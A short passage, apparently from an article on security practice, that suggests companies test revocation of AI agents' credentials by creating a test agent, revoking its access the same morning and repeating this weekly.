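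The security training organisation SANS asks companies when they last replaced all their credentials "for real rather than on paper". For agents, a real test can take little effort. A company can create a test agent, revoke its access the same morning and repeat this every week. The main effort is persuading the supplier to take part.
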